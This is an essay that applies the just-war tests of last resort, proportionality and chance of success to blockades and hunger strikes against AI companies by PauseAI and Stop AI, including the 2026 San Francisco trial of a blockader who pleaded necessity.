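# Last resort, proportionality and chance of success as tests for disruptive protest against AI development

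## The protests against AI companies and the terms of the debate

Since 2024 a small number of activists, most of them in San Francisco, have blocked the entrances of companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) by chaining the doors or sitting down in front of them. They believe these companies are developing something that could kill everyone. If they are right, blocking a door seems a mild response. But a blockade breaks the law, burdens people who may have done nothing wrong, and may well change nothing. Philosophers have long applied three tests to acts of this kind, especially war: last resort, proportionality and chance of success. Applying them to AI protest requires knowing who the protesters are, what they want and what they have done.

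### What the activists fear and what they demand

The protesters fear AI systems more capable than people that nobody can control. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI as capable as human beings at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI that surpasses them. One argument for alarm, described in Morgan's (2026) profile of the San Francisco activists, is that a very capable system whose goals do not precisely match human values may pursue those goals at humanity's expense. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates this with a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible, which carries on even if that means eliminating human beings. Experts disagree about how likely any of this is, but in 2023 the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction from AI on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. By late 2026 much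 of the protesters' concern had settled on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little or no human involvement. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*, Anthropic conceded in the prospectus for its stock market flotation that doing this without supervision would not be safe.

The demands differ in how much they would forbid and for how long. In its proposal of October that year, PauseAI (2024) asked for a halt to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The revised proposal (PauseAI, 2025) drops that threshold and asks for a "temporary pause" on the most powerful general systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI wants individual countries, above all the United States, to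 act at once, but it argues that the pause must become global because it does not expect any country or company to hold back for long while rivals continue. Stop AI goes further and demands a permanent, binding international ban on developing AGI and superintelligence. Other protesters have since added narrower aims, such as a ban on recursive self-improvement alone. About 150 people rallied outside OpenAI on 14 November 2026 for a treaty between the United States and China that would prohibit superintelligence, according to enikos.gr's *Stop The AI Race*.

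### PauseAI, Stop AI and the split over method

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, and the group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) traces the group's name to *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter the Future of Life Institute had published two months earlier. Its more than 31,000 signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. Holly Elmore leads a separate organisation, PauseAI US, and describes its lobbying and demonstrations as "democratic change through democratic means".

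Morgan reports that PauseAI's code of conduct forbids violence and requires members to comply with any applicable law. PauseAI also asks people who join its protests to pledge to avoid violence and verbal aggression, partly because, it says, violence is "the quickest way to undermine our message".

Stop AI grew out of a quarrel over that rule. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI and found they both wanted to use direct action, which means interfering with what one opposes instead of only asking others to change it. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. The two men launched Stop AI in 2024. Reichstadter, then in his forties, had already protested for other causes. In 2022 he went on a two-week hunger strike in Miami over climate change and spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

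Stop AI's case for its method depends largely on numbers. The group argues on its website that non-violent movements can reach their goals quickly "when a large enough group of people cooperate". About 20 protesters came when one of its organisers spoke outside San Francisco City Hall after her sentencing in 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Stop AI has softened its message, partly to attract more people. It once chanted "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die". After its members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, in the autumn of 2025, organisers began to talk about surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs as well as extinction.

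### From the first blockades to the end of 2026

Stop AI's first campaign was a series of blockades at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* quotes an activist who dates them "from October to February", that is, October 2024 to February 2025. In the best-documented one, on 22 February 2025, protesters chained and padlocked the front door and sat down in front of it, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors*. Police told them that they were on private property and could carry on protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain.

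The next notable protests did not obstruct anyone. On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter set up a folding chair near an entrance to Anthropic's headquarters and began a hunger strike that lasted 30 days, taking only vitamins and electrolytes. Michaël Trazzi, a film-maker and former AI researcher, followed him within days outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* mentions others in India. Trazzi had been to a short PauseAI protest and found it too easy to ignore. He thought pressing a company meant "coming every day" and "actually being annoying". Neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded.

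Stop AI then nearly broke up. Reichstadter had left in August, amid internal disputes. In November 2025 Kirchner hit Hall in an argument over access to the group's money, reportedly said that he had finished with non-violence, and disappeared. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in response to a warning that he might be dangerous. The same month, a member of the blockaders' defence team walked on stage at a San Francisco theatre and served a subpoena on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In early December officers booked Reichstadter into the county jail for allegedly breaking a judge's order to keep away from OpenAI. Stop AI's last public event of the year was a vigil at City Hall, where members prayed for the protection of every human life, including the lives of people who work at AI companies.

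In 2026 the protests grew and the penalties became heavier. More than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta in February. In April a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home. PauseAI says he had posted 34 messages on its public chat server, none containing an explicit call to violence. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and Stop AI says he stopped posting there after being told firmly that it would. On 10 August police arrested 13 students at the end of a two-hour occupation of OpenAI's Washington office (Wilkins 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). Four days later Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher whom a jury had convicted over the February 2025 blockade, began a 14-day jail term, of which she expected to serve seven days. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your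 Humanity* calls her the first person believed to have gone to jail for an anti-AI protest, presumably not counting Reichstadter, who was held the previous December before any verdict.

By then Stop AI was turning its attention to government. Kaufmyn said this change had begun before the court ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She said City Hall was the right place to demonstrate "because, really, they're the ones that need to stop those companies", and she hoped to win over the city's board of supervisors. But a city board cannot enact an international ban, so the change did little to advance Stop AI's main demand.

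It did not end blockades either. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic's shares began trading at a valuation of about $1.7 trillion, and more than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* reported two protests that day. Former Anthropic and OpenAI researchers spoke at the first, a rally for government regulation. At noon Stop AI members sat down in front of the doors. Pho's (2026) *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* reported that police acted at the request of the building's owner and had at least four people in handcuffs by 2:30 p.m. The four received citations. One was Reichstadter, who had been speaking through a megaphone, although Stop AI had announced in April that it removed both of its founders in 2025. The group evidently has no firm rules about who belongs to it or speaks for it. Reichstadter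 described the day as "the first step in mobilizing the mass collective action" that could end AI development.

Lawful protest also continued. Hundreds of people joined a PauseAI UK march through London in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Later that month, Elliot Callender began another hunger strike outside Anthropic. He wanted the company to give up recursive self-improvement and spend its money lobbying for a treaty, and he urged Californians to call their governor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*.

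### Civil disobedience, disruption and indirect disobedience

Civil disobedience is a deliberate, principled and usually public and non-violent breach of law, meant to change a law, policy or practice. Rosa Parks committed it when she defied the bus segregation ordinance of Montgomery, Alabama. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* treats the philosopher John Rawls's definition as the most widely accepted. The definition used here is close to his but looser in two ways. First, it says only that the breach is usually public and non-violent. Rawls requires both, but later writers have argued over cases such as that of Edward Snowden, who covertly copied and leaked secret files and took responsibility afterwards. Second, it Includes attempts to change a company's practices, which AI protesters often want, whereas Rawls has changes in law or government policy in mind.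 Organisations that practise civil disobedience may hold themselves to a stricter standard. Amnesty International (2024), for example, takes part only in public, non-violent acts.

Disruptive protest interferes with other people's lawful activity. The British climate group Insulate Britain, for example, blocked major roads. Much civil disobedience is disruptive, but Henry David Thoreau's refusal to pay his poll tax in protest against slavery did not interfere with anyone. Disruption can also be legal, as when ambulance workers hold a lawful strike that puts lives at risk. Someone who dislikes the OpenAI blockade may therefore object to the lawbreaking or to the interference, and answering one objection does not answer the other.

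Indirect disobedience means breaking a law one does not object to, such as trespass law, to protest against something else. Anti-war activists who stage a sit-in in a government building are an example. The AI blockades are also indirect, and it is hard to see how they could be direct, since the activists are protesting against the lack of a ban and nobody can disobey a ban that does not exist. Most scholars accept indirect disobedience because many injustices involve no law that protesters could break. The philosopher Carl Cohen preferred direct disobedience because onlookers can see at once what the protest is about. The purpose of padlocking an office door is indeed less obvious than that of defying segregation on a bus. Some Stop AI activists might reject the word "disobedience", because they claim a "right of necessity" to act against an imminent threat to their lives. The jury in Kaufmyn's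 case did not accept that defence.

### The tactics in order of interference

Not every protest needs the same justification. The table lists the main tactics from least to most disruptive to other people.

| Tactic | Example | Effect on other people |
|---|---|---|
| Petition | The open letter of March 2023 | None beyond a request |
| Permitted march | PauseAI UK in London, November 2026 | Some delay in the streets |
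| Hunger strike | Reichstadter outside Anthropic, September 2025 | Moral pressure on the company and its staff |
| Brief door blockade | Stop AI at Anthropic, November 2026 | Staff and visitors lose the use of an entrance for minutes or hours |
| Prolonged obstruction | Environmental activists occupying land to delay an oil pipeline | Work stops or slows, at a cost to the company and those who depend on it |
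| Threats or violence | The attempted firebombing of Altman's home, April 2026 | Fear, injury or death |

Petitions are one of several lawful ways to contest AI. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, examined 43 disputes over AI systems and found that people appealed directly to companies, complained to regulators, sued and demonstrated.

Hunger strikes are hard to rank against other protests. A march disrupts more people, and a hunger striker harms mainly himself. The argument for ranking the hunger strike higher is that it puts pressure on particular people, who must either give way or watch. Gandhi, who himself fasted for political ends, regarded hunger strikes as coercive and distinguished them from fasts that only seek to persuade. Callender openly acknowledged the pressure, saying it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to fast for 40 days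 or more.

Brief and prolonged blockades also work in different ways. A brief blockade mainly sends a message, because the company loses little and the public may notice. One that lasts for weeks can impose losses heavy enough to force a decision, whether or not anyone has changed their mind. The blockades of February 2025 and November 2026 were of the first kind, but Stop AI's ambition to end AI development through mass action suggests the second. PauseAI does not go as far as either. Neither group will defend threats or violence, and both condemned the attack on Altman's home.

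The three tests then ask, of any act on this scale:

- Last resort: does any less harmful means, a lawful one above all, offer a reasonable prospect of reaching the same end?
- Proportionality: is the harm that the act does excessive compared with the good one can expect it to achieve?
- Chance of success: is the act likely enough to achieve its stated aim, which may be much smaller than ending AI development?

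## How three tests for war are carried over to protest

Last resort, proportionality and chance of success come from just war theory, a long tradition of argument about when it is right to fight. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in the entry "War" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives six conditions that a country must traditionally meet before it goes to war. Three of them are these tests, though his version of proportionality gives each good and bad its proper moral weight. The other three are:

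- Just cause: the war aims to prevent the right sort of wrong, such as an invasion or a massacre.
- Legitimate authority: whoever fights the war has the standing to do so.
- Right intention: the just cause is the real aim and not an excuse.

A shorter list governs conduct during a war. Soldiers must aim only at military targets, avoid excessive harm to civilians and use the least harmful means that will work. Protest can also be judged at two levels, the whole campaign and the single blockade. Someone may think Stop AI is right to campaign but that one of its blockades did more harm than it was worth. It is harder to defend a blockade while rejecting the campaign, because a blockade is only as defensible as the cause it serves. Hurka (2014), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, makes a similar point about war, that an army without a just cause cannot do proportionate harm because its victories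 achieve nothing that could outweigh the harm.

Lazar argues that only two of the six conditions, proportionality and last resort, are strictly necessary, because a war that fails the other four might still be the least awful option. The other four matter because they help determine whether a war is proportionate and a last resort.

### How the tests fit together

To test an act for proportionality, one compares it with doing nothing. To test it for last resort, one compares it with other ways of pursuing the same end. A little notation makes the relation clearer. Let G be the good that achieving the aim would do. For any option x, let p(x) be the chance that the aim comes about if the activists choose x, and let C(x) be the harm they should expect x to cause. The balance of the option is then

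N(x) = p(x) × G − C(x)

Doing nothing, written 0, causes no harm of its own, but p(0) may be above zero because the aim may come about anyway. An act a is proportionate if N(a) is greater than N(0), which is the same as

[p(a) − p(0)] × G > C(a)

The act is a last resort if its balance also beats that of every less harmful alternative b that would itself raise the chance of achieving the aim:

[p(a) − p(b)] × G > C(a) − C(b)

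A blockade must improve on a petition's chance of success by enough to justify the extra harm. The chance of success, p(a), appears in both conditions.

Suppose a group wants an AI company to publish its safety tests before releasing a new system. Suppose also that we measure harm in hours that other people lose, and that achieving the aim is worth 1,000 of those hours. The numbers here are invented.

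| Option | Chance that the company publishes | Value of that chance | Harm | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Petition | 8% | 80 | 2 | 78 |
| Blockade | 10% | 100 | 30 | 70 |

The blockade is proportionate, because 70 is more than 50. But it is not a last resort, because its chance of success is only two percentage points higher than the petition's. That gain is worth 20 hours, and the blockade uses up 28 more hours than the petition.

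Now suppose the company has already rejected one petition and a second would achieve nothing. The petition is then no longer an alternative, and the blockade passes both tests. Finally, suppose the blockade's chance of success is 7% instead of 10%. It is still a last resort because no other option helps, but its balance falls to 40 and it is no longer proportionate. So an act can pass either test and fail the other, as Hurka says of wars.

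The last variation also shows why Hurka treats chance of success as part of proportionality. If an act makes the aim no more likely, any harm it does is excessive. Lazar largely agrees, and calls the success condition a "surmountable hurdle" because fighting can be the best option even when victory is unlikely. In the notation, a small chance is enough if G is large or C(a) is small.

Lazar would also count doing nothing as one of the alternatives an act must beat to be a last resort. That would make proportionality part of last resort, though he thinks this matters little. According to a footnote in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to War*, last resort and proportionality become the same question if the only alternative to fighting is submission. An activist who is convinced that every lawful channel is closed is in that position, so her whole case depends on proportionality.

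The notation omits some distinctions that philosophers draw. Hurka gives more weight to the harm an act directly causes than to the good it produces. If harm counts double, the original blockade's balance drops from 70 to 40 and it fails at once. He also excludes some benefits. Ending a recession through military spending cannot make a war proportionate, and by the same reasoning the comradeship activists find on a blockade cannot help justify it.

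This exclusion also protects protesters. Hurka argues that the United States was not obliged to spend the money for the 1991 Gulf War on aid to Africa instead, even if the aid would have done more good, because aid was not another way of achieving the war's aims. Likewise, critics of a blockade cannot object that the activists should have spent the morning raising money for malaria nets. But activists cannot choose a convenient baseline. They cannot defend a blockade by saying they would otherwise have smashed the windows, just as, in Hurka's view, a nation cannot justify a bad war by saying it would otherwise have fought a worse one.

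### Rawls's and Brownlee's conditions for protest

Philosophers have also listed conditions for protest itself. The best-known list is in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, taken from his book *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls assumes a nearly just democracy whose citizens accept its constitution. Protesters should target only serious, long-standing and clear injustice, above all violations of basic liberties. They should first have tried normal appeals to the majority and failed. Rawls does not require them to try every legal means, since they can always repeat an appeal, and in extreme cases they may not have to start with legal means at all. Finally, groups with equally good grievances should coordinate, because too much disobedience at once could weaken respect for the law and exhaust the public's attention.

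Brownlee (2023) gives a different list in *Expert Report*, which she prepared for a Canadian court in the case of two climate activists. Her first condition is a just cause, meaning a substantial injustice or another morally urgent situation that threatens needs people cannot help having, such as survival. The second is last resort, which protesters meet when the reasonable lawful alternatives are futile and likely to remain so. The third is parsimony, which requires that the act be no more severe than averting the threat requires, and not significantly more severe than the threat itself. Brownlee does not make coordination a separate condition, but she suggests that dissenters who fail to coordinate could fail the parsimony test.

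The second half of parsimony resembles proportionality, and Brownlee says that parsimony as a whole aligns with proportionality in human rights law. But she compares the severity of the act with that of the threat, whereas the just war test compares the harm of the act with the good it can be expected to do. If the threat is human extinction, almost any protest is less severe than the threat, even one that would do little to avert it. So only the first half of parsimony does much to restrain AI protest.

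Neither list has chance of success as a separate condition, but Rawls's other conditions partly account for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on civil disobedience, he limits protest to clear injustices partly because a majority is more likely to recognise them and agree to reform. The entry also suggests that coordination matters largely because it makes good results more likely.

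Brownlee deliberately leaves out chance of success, writing that parsimony does not "demand success". She thinks a person of conscience cannot reasonably do nothing in a real crisis. She compares the activist to someone who sees a child drowning and should at least shout for help, even if nobody comes.

That is persuasive about shouting, which burdens nobody, but less so about a blockade. Brownlee herself says it would be unconscionable to respond to an urgent situation with something one knows to be wholly futile. She says this about lawful methods, but it must also apply to unlawful ones, so her account has at least a minimum standard of success. Her last resort condition does not show that a blockade meets that standard, because an activist who has learned that petitions fail knows that p(b) is low but has learned nothing yet about p(a).

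Rawls's list is also limited to civil disobedience, which he distinguishes from "militant action and obstruction". He thinks interfering with other people's civil liberties tends to obscure the protesters' message. He accepts that militant action is sometimes justified but does not set out when. A sit-in that police end within a few hours is arguably still an appeal to the public, but a blockade that aims to stop a company from working is not. Activists who hope to end AI development through such blockades therefore cannot rely on his conditions.

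### Is imposing a risk an injustice?

Both lists start with just cause, which is the hardest condition to settle for AI protest because the catastrophe activists fear has not happened. Just war theorists are wary of acting against merely possible threats. Hurka reports that, on most versions of the theory, a nation may not attack another just because the other has weapons it may use one day.

But a company that exposes people to a danger may already be wronging them. A drunk driver wrongs the pedestrians he speeds past even if he hits none of them. If AI companies are exposing everyone to a real chance of death without anyone's consent, the injustice is happening now. And unlike a preventive war, a blockade doesn't kill anyone.

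On the opposite view, AI regulation is an ordinary policy dispute that people should settle through elections and legislation. Rawls argues that no one needs to study the consequences to see that a minority has lost the right to vote. But whether an economic policy is unjust depends on theory, statistics and "plain hunch", so he would normally leave tax law to the political process. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe also depend on all three, so the same reasoning would leave AI regulation to that process too.

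In a paper first presented in Bonn in 1983, the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar objection to people who broke the law to protest against new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe. Norman (1986) explains in *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest* that Dworkin wanted a "working theory" that would let people judge disobedience by the kind of conviction behind it, whichever side they took on the issue itself. Dworkin concluded that protest of this kind was very difficult to justify, whatever one thought of nuclear deterrence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this was because it relied on judgements of policy rather than fundamental principles of political morality.

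Supporters and opponents of the missiles could all want to avoid nuclear war but disagree about how to do it. The parallel with AI is close, because many people who build AI also say they want to avoid a catastrophe.

Robert Goodin replied in 1987 that the line between justice and policy is flimsy and arbitrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought civil disobedients should pursue the common good, including by protesting against international and climate policies. Norman liked the idea of a working theory but rejected Dworkin's conclusion about the missiles. An earlier edition of the Stanford entry adds that people may reasonably disobey for values other than justice, such as security and stability. Other writers consider private bodies, including banks and laboratories, legitimate targets as well as governments, which matters for people protesting at AI companies.

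Brownlee's version of just cause fits AI protest better than Rawls's does. Survival is the plainest example of a need that people cannot help having, and she argues that disobedience can be necessary before harmful behaviour has become catastrophic. But one of her ways of recognising a morally urgent situation gives the activists only partial support. She takes it from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who names three signs that future generations will condemn a practice:

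- The arguments against it are already well known.
- Its supporters tend to invoke tradition, human nature or lifestyle and not to offer moral counterarguments.
- Its supporters avoid facts that would force them to face what they are doing.

AI development shows the first sign but does not clearly show the other two. AI companies offer moral arguments, such as that their systems could help cure diseases, and the heads of three leading developers have publicly compared the danger of AI to that of nuclear war.

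Goodin seems right that a policy can also be an injustice, and a policy that recklessly endangered a whole population would surely be one. But this does not fully answer Dworkin, because if reasonable people doubt that the danger is serious, the protesters are asking the majority to accept a forecast. Civil rights protesters could instead ask the majority to honour principles it already claimed to hold.

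The protesters' better answer is to argue about who should decide. They can object on principle to any company taking such a gamble without the public's agreement, even if they have no firm view of the odds. This argument fits PauseAI's demand for democratic control well, but not Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban, which it would no longer support if a well-informed public voted to go ahead.

### Do tests for war suit protest?

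Even if the activists have a just cause, it is fair to ask why people who sit in front of a door should have to meet standards that philosophers developed for war.

One argument for applying these tests to protest is that they were never only about war. Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, notes that philosophers generally think a person defending herself may use only necessary and proportionate force. Harm is bad, so anyone who causes it needs to show that it achieves something a gentler method would not have. A blockade burdens employees, visitors and neighbours who never agreed to it, so its organisers owe them a similar justification.

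Lai (2019), in *Justifying Uncivil Disobedience*, applies the same standards directly to protest. He holds that disobedience must be necessary to address a wrong effectively, and that the harm it does must be proportionate to the injustice. He also takes from the ethics of self-defence the idea that proportionality permits greater harm to culpable people than to bystanders. These standards do not always favour the more polite protest, since Lai argues that vandalising public property can harm society much less than peacefully occupying an airport runway.

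Other philosophers have defended more extreme acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Avia Pasternak on political rioting, Kling and Mitchell on violent protest, and Christopher Finlay on forceful resistance. It places forceful resistance in "the realm of just war theory", where violence must be proportionate and necessary, so these tests can apply to conflicts short of war.

Blocking a door is much less serious than killing, so protest should face a much lower bar than war, and the tests allow for that. When C(a) is small, a small gain is enough to make an act proportionate. Lazar cares about success in war because wars always do significant harm, which is hard to justify if it is likely to be pointless. A sit-in that delays forty people by ten minutes does little harm, so it needs to achieve very little.

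Last resort is harder to apply to protest than the other two tests if it means that protesters must always try lawful methods first, but just as easy if it means comparing the harms and chances of success of different methods. Under that comparison, a brief trespass might be a better choice than a year-long lawful boycott that puts workers out of their jobs.

The strict reading makes most sense if people have a general duty to obey the law, because breaking the law is then a wrong in itself. Many theorists deny this duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces their scepticism mainly to A. John Simmons's 1979 work and says that most recent writers on disobedience take it as their starting point. Candice Delmas goes further and argues that the usual grounds for a duty to obey also give people duties to resist injustice.

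Lai takes no side on whether there is a duty to obey the law, but describes one account of it that could help AI activists. Christopher Wellman thinks we owe obedience because a stable state rescues everyone from great danger with little burden on each of us. If breaking a law would do more to rescue people than keeping it, that reason for obedience no longer applies. AI activists who claim to be protecting everyone's lives could argue this way. But the argument would not answer the complaint about interference, so a sceptic about the duty to obey would still have to show that the blockade was proportionate.

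Both protest lists omit legitimate authority, but AI protest shows why one might want to restore it. Lazar counts fighting without authorisation as an additional wrong, and he thinks a government may defend its people's political interests only if they have authorised it to. Critics of civil disobedience similarly complain that a minority is imposing its view on everyone else, which some call political "blackmail". Activists can reply that nobody needs permission to defend lives, and some theorists make a similar argument about war. That reply is weaker when a few dozen people claim to decide for humanity which technologies it may have.

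The language of war may also encourage escalation. In a 1913 speech, the British suffragist Emmeline Pankhurst called herself a "soldier" in a "civil war" and defended window-smashing, sabotage and arson, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Her speech does not show that the language led to the arson, since militants may choose such words to describe what they are already doing.

There is better reason to worry about how people apply the tests. Lazar says advocates of war almost always overestimate what force will achieve and overlook its unintended effects. He therefore thinks international law must stay restrictive, even though an early attack could in principle be a last resort. A small group that is certain of human extinction could easily make the same mistakes.

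Borrowing only these three tests also leaves out just war theory's ban on deliberate attacks on civilians. Hurka notes that this rule can prohibit a tactic even when the tactic would have the best outcome. Without such a rule, someone who weighed a tactic's harms against the risk of extinction could persuade themselves that actions far worse than a blockade were justified. In AI protest, the commitment to non-violence has to provide this safeguard, and it can do so only if activists refuse to reconsider it each time the stakes seem to rise.

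## How a San Francisco court applied similar tests to the OpenAI blockade

Activists who admit to breaking the law sometimes use the necessity defence, which holds that a crime was justified because it was needed to prevent a greater harm. The conditions for this defence are close to the three tests. Wynd Kaufmyn, the retired teacher who went to jail over the OpenAI blockade of February 2025, relied on it at her 2026 trial. The jury convicted her, but how the jurors viewed her argument is less clear than press reports suggest.

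### From the chained door to the jail sentence

The blockade took place on Saturday 22 February, when fewer people than usual were probably trying to get into OpenAI's headquarters. That kept the harm low, but it also makes it harder to claim that the protest held up OpenAI's work. After OpenAI called 911, the police offered to let the protest continue from the pavement. This offer matters a great deal to the case because the protesters could have accepted it and given up only the obstruction.

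The case took more than a year to reach a jury. *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025) reported that Guido Reichstadter was one of three activists facing charges in November 2025, when the court postponed the trial to 5 December. Levy dates the blockade to 2024, so the charges may also have covered an earlier protest, or the year may be a mistake.

In December the court quashed the subpoena that the defence had served on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, while he was on stage. Kaufmyn wanted him to give evidence in support of her necessity defence. According to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ last year*, she explained the blockade partly by his remark that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us". If Altman had confirmed her fears under oath, it would have been harder for prosecutors to dismiss them as unreasonable.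 Her lawyers hoped to reissue the subpoena, but there is no report that he testified.

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned about the technology, appeared as an expert witness for the defence. According to IBTimes UK, he believes companies should have to give rigorous safety guarantees before they develop more capable systems, and that it is unreasonable to let them create substantial risks for private gain. These views support Kaufmyn's claim that AI is dangerous, but they do not show that chaining a door would reduce that danger. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that Russell addressed that question.

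On 9 June 2026 the San Francisco District Attorney announced that the jury had found Kaufmyn guilty on four counts:

- interfering with a business
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business
- unlawful assembly
- refusing to disperse at a riot.

The last of these offences also covers unlawful assemblies, so the conviction does not mean that anyone rioted.

Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, told Gazetteer SF that Judge Michael Begert dismissed the business interference count "because of first amendment issues", meaning the constitutional protection for speech and assembly. Press reports in August still listed all four convictions. If Mishaan is right, three remain, including one for trespassing with intent to interfere with a business. The judge evidently did not think free speech protected the blockade as a whole.

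Kaufmyn could have received up to a year in jail and had guessed she would get about 30 days. She got 14 days, which custody credits would halve, and she could settle her fines and fees with 128 hours of community service. Mishaan planned to challenge the order to keep away from OpenAI's headquarters. There appear to be no reports of an appeal against the convictions or of how the cases against the other activists ended. When she was sentenced, Kaufmyn was the only Stop AI member to have stood trial in San Francisco.

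### What a defendant must prove

Californian judges explain the necessity defence to juries using the standard wording in the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025). The defendant has to prove six things. The table matches each one to the nearest of the three tests.

| What Kaufmyn had to prove | Nearest test | The issue in her case |
|---|---|---|
| She acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil | Last resort, because in an emergency there is no time for slower methods | Whether a catastrophe was close enough |
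| She had no adequate legal alternative | Last resort | Whether protest from the pavement, or lobbying, was adequate |
| She did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided | Proportionality | Whether a chained door was more dangerous than advanced AI |
| She actually believed her act was necessary to prevent the harm | Chance of success, as she saw it | Whether she thought the blockade would help |
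| A reasonable person would have believed the same | Chance of success, as others would see it | Whether that belief was sensible |
| She did not substantially contribute to the emergency | None of the three | Not in dispute |

The legal elements match the protest tests only loosely in places. The emergency requirement also covers just cause, since it establishes that there is something serious to prevent. The fourth and fifth elements also involve last resort, because believing that an act is necessary means believing both that it will help and that nothing gentler would. The sixth element would matter more to some activists than to others. Kaufmyn did not build AI systems, but a former OpenAI researcher who sat down in front of the same door might have to explain their own part in creating the danger.

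The third element is the easiest for an AI activist to satisfy because, like the second half of Brownlee's parsimony condition, it compares the act with the threat, here human extinction. Kaufmyn's obstacles were showing that there was an emergency, that there were no adequate legal alternatives, and that it was reasonable to think the blockade would prevent anything.

Kaufmyn also had the burden of proof. Prosecutors normally have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, but a defendant who pleads necessity has to show that each of the six elements is more likely than not to be true. A juror who agreed with her on five elements but thought the evidence on the sixth was evenly balanced would have had to reject the defence.

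### Whether the jury considered necessity

A Californian jury can consider the defence only if the judge first decides that there is enough evidence for a reasonable jury, if it believed that evidence, to accept the defence. Judge Begert had apparently not decided this when Kaufmyn's trial opened. Kaufmyn guessed that the trial would last about ten days if he allowed the defence and less if he did not.

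The judge probably allowed the jury to consider Kaufmyn's necessity defence. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal whose non-profit has loose ties to Stop AI, said the jury had "rejected" it. IBTimes UK also reports that jurors rejected her argument that the blockade was necessary. But both outlets drew on the same Guardian report, so they don't independently confirm each other, and the district attorney's announcement does not mention necessity.

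Russell's testimony is further evidence that the judge took the necessity defence seriously, because the dangers of AI have little to do with whether Kaufmyn sat in front of a door. It is not conclusive either, because a judge can hear evidence for a defence and then decide that it is too weak to put to the jury. If Begert did that, the jurors never ruled on necessity.

He would have had a recent precedent for refusing. On 30 April 2026, less than six weeks before the verdict was announced, the state appeal court for the district that includes San Francisco ruled against Wayne Hsiung, a founder of the animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere. Hsiung had led activists onto a chicken farm and a duck farm, where they removed animals they believed were suffering. The lawyer Simpson explains in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* that the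 judges rejected the necessity defence mainly because the activists had planned so thoroughly. They had consulted lawyers, hired a vet, trained volunteers and timed both visits around an animal rights conference. The judges did not think people responding to an emergency would plan this way. They also noted that Californian law lets private citizens seek official action over animal cruelty, and that there was no evidence Hsiung had tried to do so.

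Stop AI had been blockading OpenAI since the previous October, so the same reasoning could have defeated Kaufmyn's defence. That reasoning is not entirely convincing, because people can spend weeks preparing for a flood that is a real emergency when it comes, and careful planning helps prevent injuries at a protest. The planning does show that there was time to try something else, but not whether any alternative was worth trying.

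The Hsiung ruling also helped activists in one respect. The judges held that a sincere but mistaken belief that necessity made a trespass lawful could be a defence to crimes that require a specific intent, including trespassing with intent to interfere with a business. Kaufmyn faced that charge. However, a law professor and a former prosecutor had told Hsiung that his plans were legal, and there is no report that Kaufmyn had sought similar advice or argued that she had misunderstood the law.

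### The obstacle for indirect protest

An activist whose protest is indirect has a more basic problem, because the law she breaks is not the thing she wants to change. Writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western United States, Boochever (1991) concluded in *United States v. Schoon* that such an activist can never succeed with a necessity defence. The ruling does not bind Californian judges applying state law, but its reasoning fits Stop AI closely.

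In December 1989 thirty people entered a federal tax office in Tucson, Arizona, to protest against American involvement in El Salvador. They chanted, splashed fake blood on the walls and carpets and obstructed the office's work until police arrested them. The trial judge accepted that their motives were purely humanitarian but refused to consider a necessity defence. Three of them appealed against their convictions, and the Ninth Circuit upheld his refusal.

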